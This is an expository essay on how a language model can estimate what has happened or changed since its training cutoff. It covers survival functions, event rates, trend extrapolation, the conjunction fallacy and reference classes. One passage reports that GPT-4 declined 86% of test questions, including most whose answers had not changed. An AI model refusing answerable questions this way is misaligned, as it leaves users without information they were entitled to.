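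Reiter's closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions when information is incomplete. Suppose a model's training data establish that either Alvarez or Brandt will win an election held after its cutoff. The model has no record of either candidate winning, so the assumption implies that neither did, which contradicts the training data. Setting *d* to zero avoids the contradiction because each candidate's probability of winning stays at the estimate from the last polls.

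### Carrying the rule past the cutoff

Now suppose the airline copies its booking system at noon and a clerk consults the copy at six in the evening. The passenger list was complete at noon, so a missing name proves that the person had not booked by then, but she could have booked during the afternoon. A clerk who tells her at six that she has no booking is applying a sound rule to a period that the copy does not cover.

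Language models make the same error. Failing to recall a supposedly famous event from 2019 is a good reason to reject the claim that it happened, and a model trained on text about such events has had many chances to learn this reasoning. But the model also can't recall events after its training cutoff, and the lack of recall alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Unless the model compares the date of the supposed event with the end of its data, it will treat them alike.

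This mistake does the most harm when somebody reports the event. Suppose a user mentions that the finance minister resigned last week, and that people are 20 times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false. The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. A model that also wrongly treats its lack of a record as evidence against the resignation, as though *d* were still 0.95, multiplies the odds by 0.05 and returns to 10%, which cancels the effect of the user's report. Some models even tell the user that the event did not happen.

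A more cautious answer, such as "I know of no reason to think she resigned", can involve the same error. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, give a Bayesian justification for treating the absence of an argument for a hypothesis as an argument against it, but only under certain conditions. Those conditions do not normally hold when a model is asked about the months after its cutoff, because the scandal or cabinet quarrel that would have given it a reason to suspect a resignation may also have happened after the cutoff.

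A model that places its cutoff too early makes the opposite mistake, because it sets *d* to zero for months that its data covers. If asked whether an earthquake destroyed Lisbon in January 2026, a model with data to June of that year may reply that it cannot know. A model can guard against both mistakes by including a date when it denies that an event happened. Here it could say "No such earthquake had happened by the spring of 2026," which the data supports and which leaves the later period open.

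### When the detection probability is unknown

All of this takes *d* as given, and an obvious objection is that neither the developer nor the model can say what it is. The objection has no force for events after the cutoff, where *d* is zero for anything the press could only report afterwards. Before the cutoff, *d* must still lie between 0 and 1, so the answer lies between zero and *p*. A model that knows only the base rate at least has an upper limit. (The limit can fail where silence is itself a symptom of the event, as when a fire destroys the log that would have recorded it.)

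A developer can narrow the range with Lightfoot's method, by testing what share of events that certainly happened the model can report correctly. The news questions of Pęzik and colleagues are close to such a test. Dividing their average grades by the maximum of 2 gives a crude *d* of about 0.55 for the larger Gemma 3 model in its best-covered period and 0.18 for the smaller one. With *p* at 0.10, a missing record would leave a probability of about 5% that the event happened for the larger model and 8% for the smaller. These values of *d* are probably too low here, since the questions tested details, and a model may correctly report that a minister resigned but not the day.

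When *d* is uncertain, the right value to use for a single event is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a quarter is equally likely to fall well before a model's cutoff, where *d* is 0.95, or after it, where *d* is zero. The average is 0.475, and the chance that a resignation happened despite the lack of a record is 5.5%. Assuming that the data covered the quarter would give 0.6%, about a tenth as much. Nearly all of the 5.5% comes from the possibility that the data ended before the quarter.

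Small errors in *d*, the probability that a model would have heard of an event if it had happened, matter most when *d* is high. If an event has a prior probability of 10% and the model has no record of it, a model that takes *d* to be 0.99 will lower that probability to about 0.1%. If *d* is really 0.90, the correct figure is about 1.1%, roughly ten times higher.

Averaging *d* stops working when a model considers many events from the same period. Suppose ten central banks each had an even chance of raising interest rates in a certain month, and the model recalls no rise by any of them. As before, it assigns equal probability to its data covering the month (*d* = 0.95) and not covering it (*d* = 0). If the data covers the month and the banks decided independently, the chance of recalling no rise is 0.525 for each bank and 0.525¹⁰, or about 0.16%, for all ten. If the data doesn't cover the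 month, the chance is 100%. The model should conclude that its data almost certainly doesn't cover that month, and that each bank still has about a 50% chance of having raised rates. Treating each missing record separately, with the average *d* of 0.475, would have given 34%, and assuming full coverage would have given 5%.

Central banks often change rates at around the same time, so the lack of any recorded rate change from ten banks is weaker evidence of missing data than it would be if the banks acted independently. All ten may have held rates steady that month. To check, the model can look for records that would exist even if no rates changed, such as the banks' announcements that they were keeping rates unchanged.

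## Which of the facts a model learned are probably still true?

A model with data to June 2026 may know who the finance minister was that month. If someone asks in December 2027 who holds the post, the model's information is eighteen months old. The simplest policy is to assume that nothing has changed, as people do all the time. In *The Logic of Persistence*, Kautz (1986), sitting in his office, infers that his car is in the car park because he left it there that morning.

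### The frame problem

Early AI researchers found this assumption hard to write down. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described actions in formal logic so that a program could prove what would be true after a series of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates their difficulty with a red object in a house. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. From the rules "painting changes colour" and "moving changes position", a program can prove that the object is now in the garden but not that it is blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. A programmer could add a rule for everything that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 such rules. The frame problem is to find a shorter way of stating what stays the same.

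The natural solution is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default is called the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it, because adding a premise in classical logic never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow exceptions, and McCarthy proposed accepting as few exceptions to inertia as the facts allow.

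*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) showed that this proposal fails in a very simple case. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person who was alive at the start. In the expected outcome, the only exception to inertia is that the person dies when the gun fires. But another outcome also has only one exception, in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. Nothing in the logic favors either outcome, so it cannot prove that the person dies.

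People prefer the outcome where the change comes as late as possible, and later logics built in that preference. Hanks and McDermott noted that it would not always be right, because if several years passed before the shot, one could reasonably assume that the gun was no longer loaded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved, but a rule that a fact lasts until something ends it still doesn't account for how long ago anyone last checked the fact.

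The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned whether most things stay the same. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so turning the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The example is silly, but it shows that the share of facts that change depends on which facts one counts. A model therefore needs to assume a different rate of change for each kind of fact, because many answers about league tables will change by next year but few about medieval battles will.

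### Survival functions

Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, replaced the single default with a separate probabilistic rule for each kind of fact. Their program was meant for a robot foreman that had to load trucks before the drivers lost patience and left. In another of their examples, a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure that it will be gone the next time he takes that train, although he doesn't know who will remove it or when. A model can likewise infer that a fact has probably changed even if it has no record of the change.

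Each rule contains a survival function, *S*(*t*), which is the probability that a fact known to be true at one time has remained true for a further time *t*. The simplest version has a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance per unit of time that a fact which still holds stops holding:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*ht*)

The mean duration is then 1/*h*. If finance ministers serve for an average of four years, *h* is 0.25 per year, and after eighteen months

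*S*(1.5) = exp(−0.25 × 1.5) = exp(−0.375) ≈ 0.69

So there is a 69% chance that the minister of June 2026 is still in office in December 2027. If the model was only 95% sure of the name to begin with, it should multiply the two figures and give about 65%. A model that doesn't know today's date can average *S*(*t*) over the possible gaps. If the gap could be anywhere from 5 to 17 months, the average is about 0.80.

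The mean duration is easy to confuse with the half-life, the time by which half of such facts have stopped being true. With a constant hazard, the half-life is 69% of the mean, or about 2.8 years for this post. Dean and Kanazawa's program used the mean as the half-life. Doing that here would raise the probability that the fact is still true after eighteen months from 0.69 to 0.77.

After three years, the chance that the minister is still in office falls to 0.47. Her name may still be the best single guess, because the remaining 53% is split among everyone who could have replaced her. A model can reasonably name her when someone asks for a guess, provided it adds that she has more likely than not left office.

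Small chances of change add up in a long answer. Suppose a model writes a country briefing containing thirty facts, each with a 97% chance of still being true. If the facts change independently, the chance that all thirty are still true is 0.97³⁰, or about 0.40. The expected number of outdated facts is only 0.9, but a reader who needs every fact to be right has about a 60% chance of getting at least one that is outdated.

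However, facts often change together. A change of government may replace ten ministers in a day, so all ten names are more likely to still be right than if each minister were replaced independently. But if some names are wrong, many probably are. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar problem, in which a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must also update the location of a spoon resting in the cup. A model that learns of a new prime minister should lower its confidence in the names of the other ministers.

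### Changes that follow a calendar

A constant hazard spreads the chance of change evenly over time. Many offices change hands on a known date, so a constant hazard gives the wrong probability both before and after that date. Suppose a president's term ends twelve months after a model's training data ends, the chance of re-election is 60%, and presidents die or resign at a rate of 2% a year. The table compares the probability that the president is still in office under these assumptions with the probability under a constant hazard and a mean tenure of four years.

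| Months since the data ended | Constant hazard | Using the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 13 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Assuming a constant hazard makes the model too doubtful before the term ends and too confident afterwards. If the constitution doesn't allow the president another term, the 60% becomes zero, and from month 13 the model can be almost certain that someone else is in office without seeing any report of the election.

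Dean and Kanazawa recognised the limits of exponential decay, which falls fastest at the start. Many conditions are almost sure to last for a while, and most of these end around their mean duration, with a few lasting longer. With exponential decay, their robot could choose to load a truck that had just arrived before one whose driver had been waiting much longer. They therefore added an initial period without decay and suggested a survival function that falls in a straight line. They also saw that sudden drops in a survival function point to events that the rules have left out, such as an announcement that the factory will close in fifteen minutes.

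When the hazard is not constant, the age of the fact matters too. If a fact had already lasted for a time *a* when the data ended, the chance that it lasts for a further time *t* is

*S*(*a* + *t*) ÷ *S*(*a*)

Suppose the chance of still holding a post falls in a straight line from 100% to zero over eight years, which again gives a mean tenure of four years. Someone appointed just before the data ended has an 81% chance of still being there eighteen months later, while someone who had already served five years has a 50% chance. A constant hazard with the same mean gives 69% for both.

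### Predicting how long a fact will last

These calculations need a typical duration for each fact, and nobody can look one up for every question a user might ask. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained a program to estimate how long a statement stays true. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" stays true for four years.

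Zhang and Choi tested two question-answering systems on 322 questions drawn from real search queries, each with its correct answer in 2018 and in 2021. In 157 cases, just under half, the answer had changed. The questions came from a set whose answers depend on time, so this rate doesn't apply to facts in general. Both systems had been trained on the 2018 answers and were scored by exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference. T5, which answered without looking anything up, fell from 36.0 on the 2018 answers to 17.4 on the 2021 answers. DPR, which looked up passages in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, fell from 37.9 to 17.1. Accuracy roughly halved, as one would expect if about half of the answers had expired.

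The duration predictor was a version of BERT, an early language model. Zhang and Choi added the word "lasting" and two blanks to each statement and trained BERT to fill the blanks with a duration. The training examples came from a database of facts with start and end dates and, in some versions, from news sentences that mentioned a duration. The best predictors came within three years of the true duration for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for always guessing the average duration.

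Zhang and Choi then multiplied each system's confidence in an answer by the predicted probability that the answer would last at least three years, the time between the two sets of answers. This is the same calculation as in the minister example above, except that *S*(*t*) comes from a trained model. They judged the result mainly by expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the answers by confidence, divided them into ten equal groups, and averaged the differences between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy.

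| System and adjustment | Expected calibration error, T5 | Expected calibration error, DPR |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence in answers known to have changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

In their introduction, Zhang and Choi say their approach cuts this error by 50–60%, but in their detailed results the reduction is 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. Only the adjustment that used advance knowledge of which answers had changed achieved 56% and 60%. Still, the duration predictor brought both systems back to about their calibration on the 2018 answers.

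Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. Subtracting the same amount from the confidence of every answer, with the total reduction held equal, cut the error by 32% for T5 and 40% for DPR. The duration predictor did not make T5's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped DPR more. Zhang and Choi set a confidence threshold at which DPR's answers had been 55% accurate in 2018 and applied it to the 2021 answers. Of the answers above the threshold, 22.4% were right without the adjustment and 43.5% with it.

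They also asked GPT-4 the questions, with a prompt that gave its cutoff as September 2021 and the date as 12 May 2023. GPT-4 declined to answer 86% of them, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed between 2018 and 2021. It could recognise that an answer might be out of date, but it barely distinguished facts that change often from facts that rarely do.

The duration predictor's mistakes show why the age of a fact matters. One question asked when a volcano last erupted in Iceland. For 2018, the test data gives 2010 as the correct answer, which overlooks later eruptions. For 2021, it gives March 2021. The program predicted that the 2010 answer would last ten years, longer than the three years between 2018 and 2021, so it left the confidence high. But by the test's dates, that answer was already eight years old in 2018, so a ten-year duration would have ended in 2020. The program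 also predicted that the number of episodes of *Touching Evil* would change within a year, although the series had ended and the number could no longer change.

Hazard rates can themselves change. Zhang and Choi mention the world's tallest building, a record that is broken more often as technology advances. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) labelled each of the 4,031 questions in their dataset by how often its answer changes and by whether that frequency is constant or depends on the context. The leader of a cycling race may change every day in July and not at all in August, so a single average rate would be wrong for both months.

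### Outdated facts in newer models' answers

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates stale recall from confabulation, two errors that look the same to a user. In its example, a model names Thomas Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach is Luis Enrique. This is stale recall because Tuchel once held the post. Naming someone who had never coached the club would be confabulation. To tell the two apart, the study lists the start and end dates of every correct answer for 1,342 facts. A survival function can estimate the risk of stale recall, but it can't show whether the model invented the name.

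A model can give an outdated answer even when the fact changed before its training cutoff. When van Adrichem and colleagues tested base models on recurring facts, most of the answers were outdated. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found a similar effect in medicine, using 512 questions whose accepted answers had changed and scoring models against both the old and the new answers. Llama 3.3 favoured the new answers most, but it scored only 7.4 points higher on them than on the old ones.

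The elapsed time in a survival function should therefore start at the date of the model's version of the fact, which may be well before the model's cutoff. Suppose a model with data to June 2026 learned the finance minister's name mainly from text written in June 2025. In December 2027, the elapsed time is two and a half years rather than one and a half, and the chance that she is still in office is 54% rather than 69%.

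This problem is easy to see in software. Programs use a library of existing code by calling commands in its application programming interface, or API. When the maintainers plan to remove a command, they mark it as deprecated and usually recommend a replacement. According to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), an earlier study found that 37.4% of the API calls GPT-3.5 generated were deprecated. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer models may do much better. But training data still contains code written for many past versions of the same library. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated API uses.

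A command has to match the date of the user's software, so a model that assumes the latest version may be wrong where an older fact would have been right. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a test of code for specific versions of Python libraries, includes a task that needs a Bessel function, a standard function in physics. The correct command depends on whether the installed version of PyTorch is recent enough to include this function. A coding assistant failed the task even though it could search the web.

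The names of AI models go out of date especially fast. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put the typical life of a commercial model at 6–12 months, down from 18–24. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. A coding model trained on data up to January 2025 would have learned that this was Anthropic's current family. By May 2026, any program it wrote to call one of those models would have failed, because every request to a model fails once the provider shuts it down.

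Longer notice can prevent such errors. OpenAI announced a year in advance that it would close its Assistants API on 26 August 2026. A model with training data up to January 2026 could have learned that date from the announcement. If a prompt is dated September 2026, the model should conclude that the service has probably closed, however long such services usually last.

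## What new events can be inferred, and in how much detail?

In December 2027, a model whose data ends in June 2026 lacks information about the elections, earthquakes and product launches since then, and about changes to facts in its data. It can still infer some of these events from published schedules, from how often similar events happened in the past, from the direction in which a quantity was moving, or from how often unprecedented events occurred. With all four methods, an inference is less likely to be correct the more precisely it describes the event.

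### Scheduled events

Astronomers have calculated that a total solar eclipse will cross southern Spain and North Africa on 2 August 2027. If the prompt gives a later date, a model can simply state that the eclipse has happened. People keep to their schedules less reliably than the moon does, so for human events the probability has two factors:

P(happened by *t*) = P(not cancelled) × P(held by *t*, given that it was not cancelled)

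Thirty-three Summer Olympics were scheduled through 2024. The organisers cancelled three (1916, 1940 and 1944) and postponed one from 2020 to 2021. So 30 of the 33 were held, and 29 of them, or 88% of those scheduled, took place in the planned year. A model could start from 88% as the probability that the Los Angeles Games take place in 2028 as planned. But all three cancellations happened during world wars, so if the model has good reason to think there isn't one, 29/30, or 97%, is a better estimate.

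Inferring an event from its published date fails when the date is only a target. A model with data to April 2012 would have learned that Berlin's new airport was due to open that June, but the airport didn't open until October 2020. A date fixed by law or by a long-standing calendar is much more reliable than one in a construction plan. Even a reliable schedule doesn't contain results, so a model can infer from it that the 100 metres final has taken place, but not who won.

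### Recurring events

Many events have no date but happen at a fairly steady rate. Let λ be the average number per year and *t* the length of the gap in years. If the gap is divided into *n* short pieces, each has a chance of about λ*t*/*n* of containing an event. The chance that none of them does is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λ*t*) as the pieces get shorter. Therefore

P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−λ*t*)

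The survival function used for known facts also gives the chance that a new event has happened, which is the chance that "no such event yet" has stopped being true. Earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more happen about once a year worldwide, so the chance of at least one in an eleven-month gap is 60%. Those between magnitude 7 and 8 happen about 15 times a year, so the same gap almost certainly contains several. A model can't infer from these rates where the earthquakes struck.

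AI progress is a well-documented example. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single measure of a model's ability. GPT-4 led the index from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026, including those where both models came from the same company.

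Seventeen changes of leader in 28 months is a rate of 7.3 a year. At that rate, the chance that a year passes without a new leader is exp(−7.3), or about 0.07%. A model with data to June 2026 can therefore be almost certain by June 2027 that some newer model has taken the lead. There is a 94% chance that the lead has changed between 3 and 12 times in that year. The rate doesn't indicate which company leads, or with what model.

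The weak point is assuming that the rate stays the same. GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days, so there was a gap of nearly a year just before the 28 months began. Starting the count at GPT-4's release gives 5.2 changes a year and a 0.6% chance of a year without one. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the pace has fallen to one change a year, the probability of a year without a change rises to 3.7%, nearly all of it from that possibility. The model should then assign a probability of about 96% to a new leader, rather than 99.9%.

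Even if the pace has not changed, 17 events do not determine the rate exactly. A common correction averages the formula over the rates that fit the data. Here it replaces exp(−7.3) with (2.33/3.33)¹⁷, where 2.33 is the number of years observed and 3.33 includes the year to be predicted. The result is 0.2%, about three times the simple figure. The correction matters more when the estimate is based on only two or three past events.

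The formula also assumes that events are independent, and these changes of lead were not quite independent. With random timing and an average of 50 days between changes, half of the leads should have ended within 35 days. The median lead was about seven weeks, and no lead after GPT-4's reached 100 days. Developers seem to overtake one another at more regular intervals than chance would produce, which makes a year-long gap even less likely while the pace holds. In other fields, events cluster. For example, one large earthquake makes others nearby more likely, so the same average rate produces both busier periods and longer quiet ones.

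The rate also depends on what counts as an event. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, including some increases smaller than the margin of error. It also recalculates older scores as it adds tests, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven recent additions would feed into the index. GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0 in the data behind the 17 changes, but Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7 in the data of 1 September.

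### Continued trends

Prices, populations and test scores usually change by degrees, so a model can take the last value it knows and extend the trend:

expected value = last value + slope × *t*

The uncertainty around that value depends on how the quantity moves. Suppose an exchange rate has no trend, and its monthly changes are independent with a standard deviation of 2.5%. The variances of independent changes add up, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so after *n* months it is 2.5% × √*n*. That is 5% after four months and 10% after sixteen.

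That rule applies to random movement around a known slope. If the slope is wrong, the resulting forecast error grows in proportion to time, so over a long gap it outweighs the random movement. Epoch AI estimated that the top score on its index had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Uncertainty about the slope alone would make the forecast interval 5 points wide after one year and 25 points wide after five.

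We can check these estimates against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026. It scored 167, according to Epoch's page on the model. The table shows what several earlier trends would have predicted for that date.

| Starting point | Points per year | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.6) | 8.3 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150) | 15 | 166 |
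| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (154.0) | 15 | 166 |
| Line fitted to leaders from September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 | 165.3 |

The estimate that starts from GPT-5 is only partly a forecast, because Epoch AI fitted the rate of 15 points to data running to December 2025, which covers the first four months of the interval. Starting instead from Gemini 3 Pro, the last leader in that data, leaves more than nine months to predict and gives nearly the same answer.

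The last line comes from a later analysis by Epoch AI and predicts only the final three months. Its 90% interval for a new leader on 3 September ran from 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra's score was well inside. The interval was already 8 points wide at the end of the fitted data, and it reaches only about 10 points by 1 January 2027. It widens slowly because the method assumes that each new leader will land near a fixed trend line. A quantity that wanders, like an exchange rate, doesn't tend to return to a trend line, so its interval would start narrow and widen faster.

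The first row shows how extrapolating a trend can fail. Before April 2024, the top score was rising by about 8 points a year. Extending that rate from Claude 3 Opus would have given an estimate almost 20 points too low for September 2026, roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The faster pace Epoch AI found roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Even with data to December 2025, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024. A model whose data ends soon after such a break will probably have learned the old rate.

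Extending a trend also requires the right scale. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Because this length has grown exponentially, Epoch AI takes its logarithm before looking for a change in the trend. A straight line through recent values on an ordinary scale would fall far short of the next ones.

### A score that jumped

Over the same six months in which the index followed its trend, scores on one individual test jumped. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve, and the system must work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the standard interface. Someone who knew only the March result had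 no trend to extend and could naturally have guessed that scores were still close to zero.

A steady improvement in general ability can produce such a jump. Going from 0.50% to 62.7% multiplies the odds of success by about 335. Opus 4.6 scored 155 on the capabilities index and Astra scored 167. If each of those 12 points multiplied the odds on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.62, they would account for the whole rise. If each multiplied the odds by only 1.1, the score would have reached 1.6%. A forecaster in March couldn't tell these cases apart, because every score was still near zero. An average over dozens of tests is easier to predict, since scores on some tests are rising quickly while others level out near 100%.

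That calculation doesn't show that general ability caused the rise. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and a prominent new test is an obvious target. The score also depends on the harness, the program that connects a model to the test. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, published by MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, gives Astra's score as 99.9% with a different harness. A prediction that the best score would be "above 90% by September" could be right or wrong depending on which harness was used, and few people would have thought to specify that.

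### Events of a kind never seen before

None of these methods covers an event without precedent. A model that has never seen a certain kind of event has no date, rate or trend for it, but it can estimate how often unprecedented events turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate is

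P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of observations and *N*₁ is the number of kinds observed exactly once, called singletons. To see why it works, imagine a naturalist who has caught 100 butterflies, 12 of them the only specimens of their species. Remove one butterfly and ask whether its species would be new to the other 99. The answer is yes for the 12 singletons and no for the rest. If the next butterfly comes from the same population, it has about a 12% chance of being new.

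The same reasoning works for news. Suppose a model sorts 500 major stories of the past decade into kinds, and 40 of them are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next major story is of a new kind is then about 8%. If a gap contains 12 major stories, the chance that at least one is of a new kind is 1 − 0.92¹², or 63%. The model should therefore expect to have missed something it would not have thought of, though it can't tell from this estimate what that was.

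The method's estimates are fragile when there are few observations, as with Epoch's index. Epoch AI's list of leaders from September 2024 to June 2026 has 13 models: ten from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Only Anthropic appears exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next leader comes from a company outside these three is 1/13, or about 8%. If Google had also appeared only once, the estimate would rise to 2/12, or about 17%.

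Going back to GPT-4 gives 18 leaders, three of them from Anthropic, and the estimate falls to zero. Zero can't be right, because in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, only about five points behind the leader. Eighteen observations are too few to measure a small probability, so a model should also use any information it has about how close the competitors are.

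The estimate also depends on how someone divides events into kinds. If the kinds are detailed enough, every event is the first of its kind, so *N*₁ equals *N* and the next event is certain to be new. Almost nothing is new if the categories are as broad as "war" and "election". A model's memory also biases the estimate, because the model is more likely to have retained famous events than obscure ones, and the rare kinds it has forgotten wrongly appear unprecedented.

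### What each detail costs

The chance that two things are both true can never exceed the chance that either one is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The last factor is at most 1, so every added detail lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. The table below shows this for a model with data to June 2026 that is answering a question about the index a year later. The first probability comes from the rate, allowing for a 1 in 10 chance of a slower pace. The second uses OpenAI's share of the 18 leaders, 13/18. The last two are assumptions for illustration.

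| Claim about June 2027 | Chance of the new detail, given the rest | Chance of the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| A newer model has taken the lead | 96% | 96% |
| OpenAI made the current leader | 72% | 69% |
| Its name begins with "GPT-6" | 50% | 35% |
| It came out in April or May 2027 | 30% | 10% |

Each detail is plausible on its own, but the complete claim is probably false. It also sounds more informed than "a newer model has taken the lead", which is almost certainly true.

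The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied this conflict in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a philosophy graduate with a strong concern for social justice, to 142 students and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They explained it by representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable a description is by how well it fits their picture of Linda.

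Critics replied that "bank teller", next to the other option, suggests a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, the students' answer could be correct. Another experiment avoids this problem because nobody saw both options. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union during 1983. A separate group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

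Language models learn from news reports full of names, dates and causes, so a model that describes an unobserved resignation in the style of a news report will tend to add a month, a scandal and a successor. Each of these details is a separate guess, even if the model is confident about the resignation itself. The opposite mistake is to judge whether a minister has left by the likelihood of a single story. She could have left because of illness, an election, a reshuffle or a quarrel, and the chance that she has left is the sum of the chances of all these routes, which can add up even if each is small.

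Counting cases helps people avoid judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher percentage for the combination. When other students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. A model can similarly estimate in how many of 100 possible years the whole claim would come true.

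A prediction can also be too vague to be useful, as with "something happened in politics", which is certain to be true. A numerical range lets a model give up some precision without giving up all of it. For a new leader on the index on 1 January 2027, Epoch AI's fitted line gives 170, with a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.4. A prediction of exactly 170 would almost certainly be wrong, but someone planning a purchase can use the interval.

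### Which past cases count?

A base rate requires a set of comparable cases, and usually more than one set is plausible. The chance that the 2028 Olympics take place on time is 88% if we count all scheduled Games and 97% if we exclude those during the world wars. The chance of a year without a new leader on the index was 0.07% or 0.6%, depending on whether the count began before or after GPT-4's long lead. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in the nineteenth century with the example of a man who belongs to the classes of fifty-year-olds, Englishmen and people with tuberculosis, each of which has a different death rate.

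Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem arises in some form for all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Calling a model's 10% estimate for the finance minister's resignation a personal judgement doesn't remove the problem, because the judgement still has to draw on some set of cases.

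Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For the minister, that might be finance ministers in coalition governments. This advice is sensible but often leaves more than one class to choose from. If she is also in her third year in office, there may be good figures for coalition ministers and for third-year ministers, but almost none for ministers who are both. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, preferred the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant division would change the rate. If coalition ministers resign no more often than others, they don't need a separate class. But a small sample can't show that a class is homogeneous.

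Hájek's own reply is that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. There is one probability that the minister resigned given that she is a finance minister, and another given that she also serves in a coalition. Neither is the single true figure, so they don't conflict, but a model still has to decide which one to use when it answers.

Statisticians often avoid choosing by combining a narrow class with a broader one. If a narrow class has *x* events in *n* cases, and the rate in the broader class is *r*, a simple combined estimate is

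(*x* + *kr*) / (*n* + *k*)

where *k* sets how many cases the broader rate is worth. Suppose coalition finance ministers resigned in 3 of 10 quarters, against 10% for all finance ministers, and *k* is 20. The estimate is 5/30, or 17%, much closer to the general rate than to the 30% of the small sample. With 300 resignations in 1,000 quarters, the same formula gives almost exactly 30%. Someone still has to choose the broader class and *k*, but the choice matters less as cases accumulate.

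Before choosing a reference class, a model can check how much the answer depends on that choice. Every estimate of the chance that the index would go a year without a new leader was below 4%, so the model can state that the lead has changed without deciding which period to count from. Estimates of the chance that the next leader comes from a new company ranged from zero to 17% after small changes to a short list, so the record supports saying little more than "unlikely".

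## How does the inference change when the gap lies inside the record?

A model can only reason about events after its training cutoff by working forward from its training data. A gap inside the record has data on both sides. If an archive lost its files for 2015 but kept those for 2014 and 2016, a researcher can also reason backward from 2016. Damaged inscriptions, years when a pollster skipped a question, and deleted stretches of an AI agent's work often leave gaps like this. These gaps also raise a problem that a training cutoff doesn't, because something that happened during the gap may be why the record is missing.

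### Evidence from both sides

Suppose again that an exchange rate has no trend, and that its monthly changes are independent with a standard deviation σ of 2.5%. In an open gap, the variance after *t* months is σ²*t*, which grows without limit. Now suppose the record resumes at month *T*. Working backward from that value gives another estimate for month *t*, with variance σ²(*T* − *t*). The forward and backward estimates depend on different monthly changes, so their errors are independent. The best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, and the combined variance satisfies

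1/variance = 1/(σ²*t*) + 1/(σ²(*T* − *t*))

variance = σ²*t*(*T* − *t*)/*T*

The table gives the standard deviation for a gap of sixteen months.

| Months into the gap | Open gap | Closed gap |
|---|---|---|
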